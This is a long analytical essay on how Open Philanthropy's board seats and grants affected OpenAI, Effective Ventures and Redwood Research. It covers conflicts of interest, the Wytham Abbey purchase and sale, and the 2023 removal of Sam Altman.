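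Karnofsky was not a recipient of the September 20 exchange, although it concerned who would control OpenAI and he was one of two directors responsible for governance. The founders seem to have negotiated among themselves. His absence from the exchange is only moderate evidence that he was left out, because the published emails come from a dispute about Musk, and Karnofsky may have discussed the plan with the founders elsewhere.

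Musk, who was both a director and a donor, also used his donations as leverage. In August 2017 his adviser held back a quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep withholding it, according to The Verge. In September Musk told the founders he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Earlier that month he had written that there is "basically never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal." But in the same email he asked for the right to appoint four directors of the new company and said he would initially control it, so he evidently thought seats mattered even if votes were seldom close.

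### A more powerful board, a less important donor

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had created a company within the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' profits. According to The Verge, a 2018 draft of the terms stated that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit, and advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation."

Karnofsky's seat became more powerful on paper, because the nonprofit's board now controlled a company that could raise very large sums, but Open Philanthropy's money became much less important. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times the whole grant, and after that OpenAI had little reason to worry about losing a $10 million annual donation. Any influence Karnofsky still had must have come mainly from the seat itself and his ability to persuade people.

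Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI adopted a for-profit structure in 2019. Either he had come to accept a for-profit company or his objections failed. The first is quite plausible, since the 2019 version capped profits and left the nonprofit in charge, while the 2017 version might have left Musk in charge. It would be very useful to know what Karnofsky told the board about the change, and whether he helped bring about the cap or the nonprofit's control.

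The grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for longer, even without the board seat. The commenter who had examined the 2016 messages thought that without Open Philanthropy's money, OpenAI would most likely have needed new funds sooner and created the company earlier.

By 2021, OpenAI's website listed nine directors, three of them employees. On a board of that size, Karnofsky's vote alone would rarely have decided the outcome.

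### From Karnofsky to Helen Toner

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded a rival, Anthropic, with other former employees. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic.

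Karnofsky kept the seat for about a year after the grant's three-year term ended in 2020. He left the board because of a conflict of interest between his family and OpenAI, not between OpenAI and its funder. Recusal would hardly have worked, because almost any important board discussion could have mattered to Anthropic. Another Open Philanthropy employee, Luke Muehlhauser, later sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

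Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Many people have assumed that she inherited Karnofsky's seat, and the timing fits. OpenAI announced her appointment while its website still listed Karnofsky, and his name later disappeared from the site. But the claim that he chose or endorsed her began as speculation by an outside writer. Someone else reasoned that Open Philanthropy had bought a seat and could fill it as it saw fit.

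Other people who followed OpenAI believed instead that Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after Karnofsky left, and that the 2017 deal had never bound future boards. The grant page is more consistent with this view, because it says that Karnofsky will join the board but does not mention any right to name a successor. Karnofsky may well have recommended a former colleague he knew to be interested in AI policy, but the other directors could have ignored a recommendation.

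Sutskever's testimony in Musk's lawsuit provides a little more evidence that Toner did not join the board as Open Philanthropy's representative. In October 2025, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked him whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and he said he had "vague knowledge of that." He had served on the board with both Karnofsky and Toner, so he would probably have remembered more clearly if she had joined as the funder's representative. However, he was recalling events from four years earlier and may have paid little attention to them.

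### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders (Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. If Altman and Brockman had both voted against this, three votes would only have produced a tie, so all four were necessary, including Toner's.

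A single board seat matters most in rare, contested decisions like this one. If Toner had been acting for Open Philanthropy, the funder would have had a decisive vote on who ran one of the world's leading AI companies, six years after making a $30 million grant.

The available evidence suggests that the board removed Altman for other reasons. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." He wrote it because the outside directors had asked for evidence, and he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Toner, in an interview covered by Fortune (2023), said the board had acted because of a lack of trust, not over AI safety. She had a reason to present the decision that way, but Sutskever's testimony supports her account. The complaints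 came from senior people inside OpenAI, and Toner had left Open Philanthropy's staff before she joined the board.

The case for indirect influence is more serious. All three outside directors had some connection to the funder or its main donor. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that Open Philanthropy funded, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. Sutskever testified that over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, where Karnofsky's wife was president. He said he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

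Such connections may have affected whom the directors trusted and what they thought OpenAI's mission required. But people in a small field can share an outlook without taking instructions, and none of the three worked for Open Philanthropy, which could not dismiss them and had no large grant to OpenAI left to withhold. Any influence it had on the decision probably came through people who had absorbed similar ideas years earlier, which is much weaker than having a say over strategy.

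The association was also a burden for Toner. Press reports say that some people at OpenAI worried about the influence of effective altruism before the dismissal, and that some of these worries centered on her. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave. Colleagues who suspect a director of serving someone else may discount what she says, even when they are wrong.

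The seat also did not guarantee early information. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Her account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but it concerns a simple fact that other directors could contradict. A board member learns early only what managers choose to report or what she can find out herself. Karnofsky's weekly visits might have been a better source of news than the board's official papers.

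The dismissal lasted less than a week. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts that OpenAI's executives told the board the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that Toner and McCauley left the board when he came back. Sutskever later said the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last, and a funder holding one of their seats would have been unlikely to do better.

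### Whether the seat lent OpenAI legitimacy

The earliest criticism of the deal concerned what OpenAI gained from it. Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI. A month after the announcement, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a respected funder of AI safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that a year later, people deciding how to help with AI safety would see it as an endorsement.

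Several readers disagreed. One, who disclosed a friendship with someone closely linked to both organizations, wrote that OpenAI already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. Another pointed out that a pledge is not the same as money received, so $30 million might be a significant sum for OpenAI after all. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because a larger OpenAI would increase the danger from AI.

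Donation figures published since then support the reader who doubted the pledges. Open Philanthropy supplied over a fifth of what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit, not 3%, so the grant's supposedly small share is no longer a reason to think that OpenAI was really after approval. The argument then rests mostly on Hoffman's reply, which depends on whether OpenAI made the world more dangerous and whether Karnofsky's presence reduced that danger enough to compensate. In 2023, two people tried to compare these effects with invented numbers. One suggested that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would easily justify making the AI race 0.001% faster, but thought the real speed-up was much larger. The other leaned toward thinking that even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good, but was very unsure.

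Hoffman's claim about endorsement was better supported. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" and expected that general support for the lab would probably be beneficial in itself. Readers could reasonably take this as approval. Even a defender of the grant named implicit endorsement as its main downside, because it might have encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI. The defender guessed that such employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but did not think most of them worked there because of the grant.

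Hoffman also argued that if OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him to talk, and nobody would have thought that Open Philanthropy was backing the lab. A donation combined with a board seat, at OpenAI or elsewhere, looks like an exchange of support for influence. A director can at least try to limit this impression. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now oversees the company, appointed Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers named in the 2017 disclosure, to its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

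### Whether Open Philanthropy gave up the seat too easily

Other critics think that a seat on OpenAI's board was well worth $30 million and that the mistake was to lose it. One said the seat was probably among the most important assets that people concerned about AI safety had, and was surprised that they had made so little effort to keep it. By this critic's count, about half the board seemed to be on the side of AI safety at the start of 2023, and none of it was a year later.

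Karnofsky could hardly have stayed after his wife helped to found a competitor, so the complaint must be about what happened to the seat afterward. If Open Philanthropy had no right to choose his successor, it could only make suggestions, and the board did appoint a former Open Philanthropy employee. A critic might answer that in 2017, when OpenAI wanted its support, Open Philanthropy should have negotiated a lasting right to choose who held the seat. NCFP's sample clause gives a foundation such a right only until the grant ends, which would have been 2020. OpenAI's founders might have refused anything longer in return for three years of funding. A reserved seat also would not have prevented the directors' defeat in 2023, since they already had enough votes and still had to give way.

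Another criticism is that the seat achieved little, since the board failed to remove Altman for good. A defender of the grant replied that when the board dismissed him, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would not return, and that if he had stayed out, nobody would call the effect on governance underwhelming. This is a fair objection to judging a decision only by its result. But it credits the 2017 grant with Toner's vote, which assumes without proof that she would not have been on the board otherwise.

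## Effective Ventures: a grant investigator and two FTX associates as trustees

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, was also a trustee of Effective Ventures. This British charity depended far more on Open Philanthropy than OpenAI ever did. It housed about ten projects. The best known were the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups for the effective altruism movement, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Others worked on AI risk, notably the Centre for the Governance of AI. Each project had its own director and budget but was not a separate legal entity, so the charity's trustees had legal authority over all of them. A sister charity in the US had its own board.

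Open Philanthropy supplied £39.0 million of the British charity's £62.0 million income in the year to June 2023, or 63%, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). The next year its share was 45%. But about £12.7 million of that year's income went to two funds that mainly pass donations on to other organizations, so Open Philanthropy probably supplied well over half of the money for the charity's own work.

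### Claire Zabel's two roles

Claire Zabel joined the UK board in 2019. At Open Philanthropy she ran a program that encouraged people to work on long-term risks. In that role she was the grant investigator for the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic country house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Good Ventures' database entry for the funding, *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue*, lists two grants from December 2021 totaling £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run the venue.

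Zabel explained the purchase publicly after it became controversial in late 2022. Owen Cotton-Barratt had requested the funding, and he and his wife contributed a small part of the cost. Open Philanthropy committed its share in November 2021, when money for this kind of work seemed plentiful, partly because of a new donor, the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy was experimenting with approving requests by default if they were ready to go, and with giving people outside its staff more influence over spending.

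Zabel's team had surveyed about 200 people interested in long-term risks, and many said in-person events had strongly influenced them. Renting a venue often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event, and good venues filled up early. Because the charity could resell the house, the team estimated the real cost in the low millions of dollars. It thought a financial loss was quite possible but losing most of the investment was unlikely.

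The team also had doubts. Cotton-Barratt was leading the project but did not want to manage the house himself. The team also worried that renovation might cost more than he forecast, that the purchase might be moving too fast, and that there might not be enough good events to use the building. Open Philanthropy told him that it would check how much the venue was used and discuss selling it if things went badly.

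A reader then asked whether Zabel had been the key decision-maker on a grant to a charity whose board she sat on, and she confirmed it. She had joined the board partly because "we foresaw synergies between the roles," including her work as grant investigator for the charity. Leaders at both organizations knew she held both roles, and the charity did not pay her.

Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* also names Zabel as investigator of a $500,000 grant to the same charity, which at the time used the name of its best-known project. For a $7.5 million award in February 2021, however, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* names a committee as the grant investigator.

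Zabel's account gives little sign that Open Philanthropy used its seat to impose a plan on the charity. The idea came from outside Open Philanthropy, which was trying to give up some of its control. If the seat had any effect, it more likely gave the charity a well-informed advocate at its main funder. Even that is uncertain, because Open Philanthropy was approving many requests at the time.

However, the dual role weakened the outside check that a grant investigator normally provides. A trustee could have pressed the charity to settle the doubts about renovation costs and management before it bought the house. Zabel could ask about them on behalf of either organization, but the grant went ahead with them unresolved. She did not say whether she took part when the trustees approved the purchase.

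### Whether the funder could waive the conflict

One critic had worked in nonprofits for 12 years and won money from at least 50 grantmakers, mostly in Britain. He had never come across a funder that took a board seat, and was astounded that a trustee could assess an application for more than £10 million from her own charity. He thought the conflict was easy to avoid, because almost anyone else at Open Philanthropy could have investigated the grant.

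A defender of the arrangement agreed that there was a conflict but considered it mild, because Zabel had no personal interest in the outcome and was in effect the funder's representative on the board. Open Philanthropy and the donor behind it could therefore decide that her inside knowledge was worth the risk. Removing the conflict entirely would have meant keeping her out of the evaluation and losing the knowledge that justified her seat. If she had only advised a colleague, the funder would have lost some of that knowledge and still had part of the conflict.

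This is a reasonable argument against excluding Zabel completely, but not against choosing a different investigator. A colleague could have consulted her, discounted her enthusiasm where necessary and made a separate recommendation. Open Philanthropy would have kept most of her knowledge and gained a second opinion. This was probably practical, since Open Philanthropy had used a committee earlier that year, though a committee helps only if the trustee does not dominate it.

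The critic also pointed out that an organization can waive a conflict unwisely. He imagined his own charity paying his wife $300,000 for services over three years after following every procedure, and doubted that "we waived it" would satisfy an auditor. The defender replied that a charity can buy such services elsewhere, whereas only a trustee could bring Zabel's knowledge to the evaluation. Another difference is that the wife would have made money from the arrangement, and Zabel did not.

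By late 2021 Zabel had been a trustee for more than two years. Anyone in that position has some stake in the charity's reputation, whatever their reason for joining, and a legal duty to act in its interests. Another commenter was therefore too generous in thinking that board membership is a problem only when it comes with motives such as money, reputation or friendship, and that someone who joins a board as a grantmaker has none of these.

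Even the defender believed that Open Philanthropy should have disclosed the dual role from the start, and that the donor needed to know about it for a grant of this size. A year after the commitment, Open Philanthropy still had not published the grant, which Zabel attributed to a backlog. A commenter had argued that a board seat adds more transparency than power, but outsiders can hardly benefit from that transparency if they do not know that the trustee also recommends the grants.

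Effective Ventures later disclosed the relationship in a note on related parties in its annual report. It wrote that Zabel and her colleague Eli Rose, who became a trustee in February 2024, had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about its projects. It also wrote that Patrick Gruban, a trustee who helped to run a German group that received grants from the charity, took no part in decisions about those grants, but it gave no such assurance about Zabel and Rose.

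A waiver also could not protect everyone whom the purchase might harm. A funder can accept a risk to its own money, but other organizations had no say in the purchase. Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that he regretted not objecting. He had not foreseen that people would mock the house as an "effective altruist castle," which hurt the reputations of uninvolved organizations. Zabel also regretted that the discussions had focused on how the purchase would reflect on Open Philanthropy.

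### The sale of Wytham Abbey

The venue hosted about 30 workshops and conferences in the year to June 2023 and planned about 40 for the next, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). It held about 20 before the project closed. In March 2024 the trustees decided to sell the Abbey. They said they made the decision after input from its major donors.

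Berger specified that Open Philanthropy had agreed with Effective Ventures in advance that it would ask for a sale if the venue turned out not to be cost-effective enough, and that it had recently made that request. An observer remarked that the charity would have had to damage its relationship with its main funder and find other money to run the house if it wanted to refuse. In practice, the funder got a grantee to close a project and sell a very large asset. This is the clearest case of influence over strategy at Effective Ventures, and grant terms and money are enough to explain it.

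Open Philanthropy was also unusually well represented on the board at the time. Rose had joined on February 9 and Zabel did not leave until March 28, so Open Philanthropy employees held two of the four or five seats for almost all of March. The announcement did not say whether they took part in the decision.

Some people suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted to get rid of the Abbey because it was an embarrassment. The employee who had evaluated the venue (not Zabel) replied that the recommendation rested mainly on cost-effectiveness, and that public relations was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. The Abbey's running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would now pay for its benefits, although the Abbey would have easily met the standard used before FTX collapsed in November 2022.

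This is moderately good evidence that Zabel's conflict does not explain the original grant. A colleague who was not a trustee would apparently also have liked the venue under the looser standard of 2021. But the comparison covers only running costs, and the purchase price proved to be the larger problem.

The charity put the house on the market in summer 2024 at the price it had paid. Property experts then advised a large reduction, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The charity wrote £8.6 million off the building's value of about £14.6 million, a loss of 59%, and completed the sale for £6 million in November 2025. Open Philanthropy had thought such an outcome unlikely. A reader had warned in the original debate that the resale price of such an unusual property would depend on who happened to be looking for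 one.

Most of the money lost had come from Open Philanthropy, which supports the view that the conflict was mainly a matter for the funder. But the charity also put about £280,000 from its general funds towards running the house in the year to June 2025, when the house hosted no events.

### Two trustees with roles at FTX

The bankruptcy of FTX, which made Open Philanthropy stricter, also led a regulator to look into Effective Ventures. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison. Nick Beckstead, a trustee of Effective Ventures, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Another trustee, William MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. MacAskill had served on the charity's board since its founding more than a decade earlier, according to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, so he was already a trustee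 when he took on the role with the funder.

According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and eight days later the charity reported to the Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates, and that two trustees had connections to them. On December 2 the trustees told the Commission that they had excluded both men from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on December 19 to examine the risk to the charity's assets, the trustees' relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest.

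The Commission was satisfied with how the trustees had handled the charity's assets. They had set the FTX money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. Such clearance protects people from money-laundering charges when they handle property that may be criminal. After taking independent legal advice, the charity agreed to return about $4.2 million in a settlement that did not involve the Commission.

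It was more critical of how the charity had managed conflicts of interest. The two trustees' connections led to "a lack of clarity" about whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. The charity's governing document had rules on conflicts, but trustees and staff had received no formal training in recognizing, reporting or resolving them. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined.

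Nevertheless, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. A charity that does not require disclosure may have few records of conflicts, so a lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual. But the Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents and information from the trustees and from third parties.

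The inquiry covered relationships with funders in general, but its published conclusions about conflicts concern FTX. They mention neither Open Philanthropy nor Wytham Abbey, so they do not settle whether Zabel's dual role was acceptable.

The Commission found a weak procedure but did not identify any decision that FTX had changed. Still, uncertainty about a trustee's role can affect strategy, because staff might have taken a remark by Beckstead as a hint about what FTX would fund. The inquiry did not report such a case. In the press release accompanying its findings, the Charity Commission (2024) said only that the capacity in which the two men acted was "not always clear."

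The effect of FTX's money is easier to see. Project Solve, which encouraged young people to work on global problems, had no other source of funds and closed when FTX collapsed. It would have depended on that money even if no FTX associate had been on the board.

Recusal protected the decisions about FTX but left the board short of people. Zabel wrote that the charity had concluded it could not put a trustee on leave, because that would conflict with a trustee's duties. She described the board as "somewhat underwater" and said many of the same events were also creating urgent work in her main job at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead resigned in August 2023. MacAskill, who was still excluded from a significant part of the board's business, resigned in September.

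### A board of three

Their departures left Zabel, McCauley and Lincoln Quirk as the only trustees until February 2024. In November 2023 these three decided to turn all the charity's projects into independent organizations, and they expected to wind up Effective Ventures afterward. Zabel, an employee of the main funder, thus had one of the three votes on this decision.

If the other two trustees were each equally likely to vote yes or no, Zabel's vote would decide the outcome half the time. If each had an 80% chance of voting yes, it would do so 32% of the time. A single trustee could also delay a plan without winning a vote, because the board usually deferred a resolution for further discussion if anyone opposed it.

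There is little reason to think that Zabel used this power to make the charity break itself up. Making the projects independent would also reduce the number of organizations that a single trustee could oversee. *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, published in February 2024, explained that Zabel and McCauley had both wanted to leave the board about a year earlier but had stayed to guide the charity through the crisis, decide its future and finish recruiting their successors.

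But when Zabel left, another Open Philanthropy employee remained on the board: Rose, who had moved over from the board of the US charity. The appointment was formally the UK trustees' choice, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy regarded the seat as its own.

The concentration was greater on the US board. Rebecca Kagan resigned from it in April 2023 because she disagreed with the two boards' strategy, according to *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*. The board then elected Rose and Zach Robinson, a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. A reader noted in a comment on the update that every board member was now a current or former member of Open Philanthropy. A commenter in the 2023 debate on funder seats was worried about this kind of board. The UK board, by contrast, added Gruban, who had publicly criticized the governance of Effective Ventures and similar organizations,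 according to *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*.

The UK charity also now keeps a register of conflicts, asks about them at the start of every board meeting and trains new trustees. These measures should reveal undeclared conflicts, but they would not necessarily have prevented Zabel's, which leaders at both organizations knew about and accepted. In June 2025, Rose was one of three trustees, and Open Philanthropy had supplied 59% of the charity's income over the previous year.

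## Redwood Research, and who sits on AI safety boards in 2026

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started in 2021 and studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that act against human interests. An employee of its funder, Open Philanthropy, sat on its board from the first year, whereas Effective Ventures was already an established charity when an Open Philanthropy employee joined its board. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, an early recruitment notice, lists three board members: Nate Thomas, the chief executive; Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI; and Holden Karnofsky, by then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives.

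### A small board and a large funder

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood in 2021, totaling $9.42 million. In 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. About a third of this money went to Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran for people working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff often worked there, and it paid Redwood for the space in addition to its grants.

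Redwood received $35.3 million in contributions from 2021 through 2023, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The grants above equal 57% of that total. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a machine-compiled reference page, lists another $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, which would raise the share to 72%. Either way, Redwood depended on Open Philanthropy about as heavily as Effective Ventures did.

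Karnofsky was also Redwood's unpaid treasurer, so someone who helped run the funder was both on the grantee's board and nominally responsible for its finances. Small nonprofits have to give such titles to somebody, and this one may have involved little work.

The size of the board mattered more. A single vote could easily decide the outcome, as at Effective Ventures when it had three trustees. Karnofsky and Christiano could also outvote Thomas, so they could reject his budget or replace him. Karnofsky never had that much formal power at OpenAI, where he was one of up to nine directors.

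### Directors who handled the funder's grants

Nick Beckstead, who also had a role in the Effective Ventures case, was the grant investigator for the 2021 grants, so someone other than Karnofsky assessed Redwood, at least at first. This was a limited safeguard, because one of Beckstead's own chief executives sat, or was about to sit, on the board of the organization he would have been assessing.

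Beckstead and two colleagues who worked on AI safety grants left Open Philanthropy in 2021. For a while nobody ran the program, and Karnofsky was "personally handling bigger grants (e.g. Redwood Research)," Ajeya Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* (2023). Cotra, an Open Philanthropy employee who later took over the program, did not specify which Redwood grant she meant, but the dates fit the $10.7 million one. If she meant that one, Karnofsky recommended a grant to an organization where he was a director and the treasurer. Open Philanthropy does not mention his seat on its page about that grant.

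Claire Zabel also investigated grants to a charity whose board she sat on, but she had superiors at Open Philanthropy who could overrule her. Apart from a co-chief executive and a donor, few people were in a position to challenge Karnofsky's recommendation. The grant was also a large part of the program. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022, so $10.7 million would be more than two-fifths of that.

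The overlap may have continued under Cotra, who began running the technical program in early 2023 and joined Redwood's board the same year. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* describes her as a board member who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety research. It is unclear whether she worked on a grant to Redwood while on its board. Recusal would have been awkward, since for part of 2023 she was apparently the only person evaluating grants in that field. Someone from another program, who probably knew the research less well, would have had to replace her.

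Redwood's 2024 tax filing, which the website Siviq reproduces, describes a rule for contracts and transactions in which a director or officer has a financial interest. The director must disclose the relevant facts, a majority of the disinterested directors must approve, and the terms must be fair to Redwood. A foundation employee who recommends a gift to Redwood makes no money from it, so the rule does not cover her conflict of loyalty. Redwood may have dealt with such conflicts informally.

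### Whether the conflicts led to overfunding

In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that Open Philanthropy had given a lot of money to an immature organization, and that conflicts of interest without adequate checks might be partly responsible. Redwood received its first grants when it had little track record beyond its founders' reputation. By the critics' estimate, Redwood had about 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic lab at Berkeley, without producing 3.5 times as much. They admitted that the two groups had similar numbers of people working on alignment, so Redwood compared better by number of researchers than by funding.

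Redwood had left much of its research unpublished. The critics thought it had little reason to write up its work for outside evaluators, because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, already knew its plans through the board, the staff and the shared office. If they were right, Open Philanthropy's closeness to Redwood made it harder for anyone else to check whether the grants were sensible. Other funders would have had less information, which could have kept Redwood dependent on Open Philanthropy. The critics also thought Redwood had other reasons not to publish, including the time it takes and doubts about the quality of the results.

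Several researchers objected to how the critics had judged Redwood. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, wrote that the critics' method would make almost any ambitious research program look bad in its early years. Another reader thought the board seat was normal and responsible, and pointed out that investors in FTX had been faulted for not having a seat on its board. That is a fair defense of having a seat, but it does not justify letting the person who holds it handle the grant.

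Neel Nanda, who does similar research, doubted that Redwood's funding had left less for others. He thought Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend and would not have given other labs much more if Redwood had not existed. Steinhardt replied that grants also take up grantmakers' time. He guessed that Redwood took up more of it than most grantees because of the board connection, and he was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices.

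Cotra replied that she had been slow to contact the academics on his list but had not rejected them. When he sent their names in late 2022, she was working full-time on applications from organizations that had lost funding in the collapse of FTX. She expected to end up agreeing with many of his suggestions.

Her answer suggests a less sinister explanation for at least part of what the critics saw. An overworked grantmaker will find it easiest to fund an organization whose people and plans she already knows, and she will know an organization much better than the rest if she sits on its board. The effect could be the same as favoritism even if she judges every grant honestly.

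The critique does not show that the conflicts caused the large grants. Beckstead had recommended nearly as much in 2021 as Redwood received in 2022, and respected researchers outside Open Philanthropy had also praised the new organization. Money for AI safety was also unusually plentiful, and the FTX Future Fund awarded Redwood $6.6 million, which Redwood never received. The critics also mentioned personal relationships between people at Redwood and at Open Philanthropy. A reader asked whether those people could have affected the grants and whether the dates matched. Without answers to those questions, the relationships are weak evidence.

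### The advice to grow more slowly

In a long reply to the critics, Thomas said he thought Redwood's most important error had been scaling up too quickly, and he called it unforced. "Holden and Ajeya expressed concerns to me about this multiple times," he wrote. He had gone ahead because the field was confusing and he feared that if Redwood waited for a clearer plan, it would learn more slowly and fewer people would have a chance to contribute.

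This is one of the few published accounts of what a funder's representative advised a grantee to do and what the grantee then did. The representative advised Redwood to be careful about growing, but it grew anyway. Its spending rose from $2.3 million for part of 2021 to $12.8 million in 2022. About 10 people had left by the time of the critique, some of them laid off.

Thomas's account is fairly credible because he was admitting a mistake. He had some reason to be generous to his main funder, whose staff would certainly read his reply, but he is very unlikely to have invented repeated warnings that both people could deny.

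Karnofsky probably did not need his seat to give this advice. Thomas remembered the same warning from both Karnofsky and Cotra, though Redwood's filing for 2022, the year its spending grew fastest, lists Karnofsky as an officer and does not mention Cotra. Cotra was a knowledgeable employee of the main funder and could easily talk to Redwood's leaders, at Constellation or elsewhere. Karnofsky's seat gave him a formal reason to comment on hiring, but he would have had many other chances to do so.

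Money had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. The 2022 grant came to about $7.1 million a year, roughly three times what Redwood had spent in 2021. Even without the third or so that went to the office, the grant made rapid growth much easier, whatever Open Philanthropy's staff said about hiring. Open Philanthropy could have given less, or paid in stages as Redwood's research plan became clearer.

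Karnofsky may have held back on principle. He has written that directors should evaluate the chief executive but mostly advise on other matters, and the pace of hiring is the kind of decision he would leave to management. Alternatively, his two roles as grantmaker and director may have made him less forceful. A grantmaker who thinks a grantee is growing too fast can reduce the next grant, and a director can vote against the budget. Someone who does both jobs may feel that a friendly warning is enough, and has no colleague in the other role to ask why nothing has changed.

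The episode somewhat supports Jenny Shilling Stein's claim that a funder on a board is only one voice among several. Thomas, a chief executive, heard his main funder's concerns more than once and felt free to ignore them. But he apparently faced no threat to withhold money, so his experience does not show what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had insisted.

### Who shaped the research

Karnofsky did influence how Redwood presented its work. Redwood's first big project tried to build a filter so reliable that an AI system would never continue a story in a way that described an injury. The techniques made the filter somewhat more robust, but the first write-up overstated the results. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood, recalls that a number of people complained, "most helpfully, Holden," and that Redwood then published an apology and a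 more careful account of its conclusions.

That intervention was useful and suggests that Karnofsky had not become an uncritical advocate for Redwood. But it concerned accuracy rather than what Redwood should work on. Other people were making the same complaint, and a reader without a board seat could have made it just as well.

Christiano had a clearer influence on the research agenda. He proposed one of Redwood's first projects, and when Redwood decided in late 2021 to study the internal workings of AI models, he thought the idea reasonable and suggested ways to start. He was not on Open Philanthropy's staff, though he had advised it on technical questions. Redwood's leaders listened to him because they respected his research, and he could have given the same help without being a director.

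The researchers seem to have decided on their own to turn away from that work. Shlegeris remembers spending a week alone in a classroom in December 2022, during a break in a training program, and increasingly doubting that the approach made sense. Greenblatt says they were already growing pessimistic because their results had not gone very far. Neither of them mentions pressure from the board or the funder when describing the decision.

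Shlegeris also attributes Redwood's early ambition to competition with Anthropic for staff, a reason unrelated to Open Philanthropy. Redwood wanted to be the natural place for AI safety researchers to work. He felt pressure to project strength and now regrets it.

### Who governs Redwood now

Christiano left Redwood's board in June 2023 and Karnofsky left that November. Cotra stayed until August 2024, so Open Philanthropy still had an employee on the board for about nine months after Karnofsky left. As with Zabel and Eli Rose at Effective Ventures, it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy regarded Cotra's seat as its own.

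At the end of 2024, Redwood's three directors were Thomas, Shlegeris and Ammon Bartram. Shlegeris had become chief executive in 2023. Thomas remains chair, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, and runs Constellation, an office that Redwood created and that is now a separate organization. Redwood therefore has a board interlock with Constellation, but no longer has one with Open Philanthropy.

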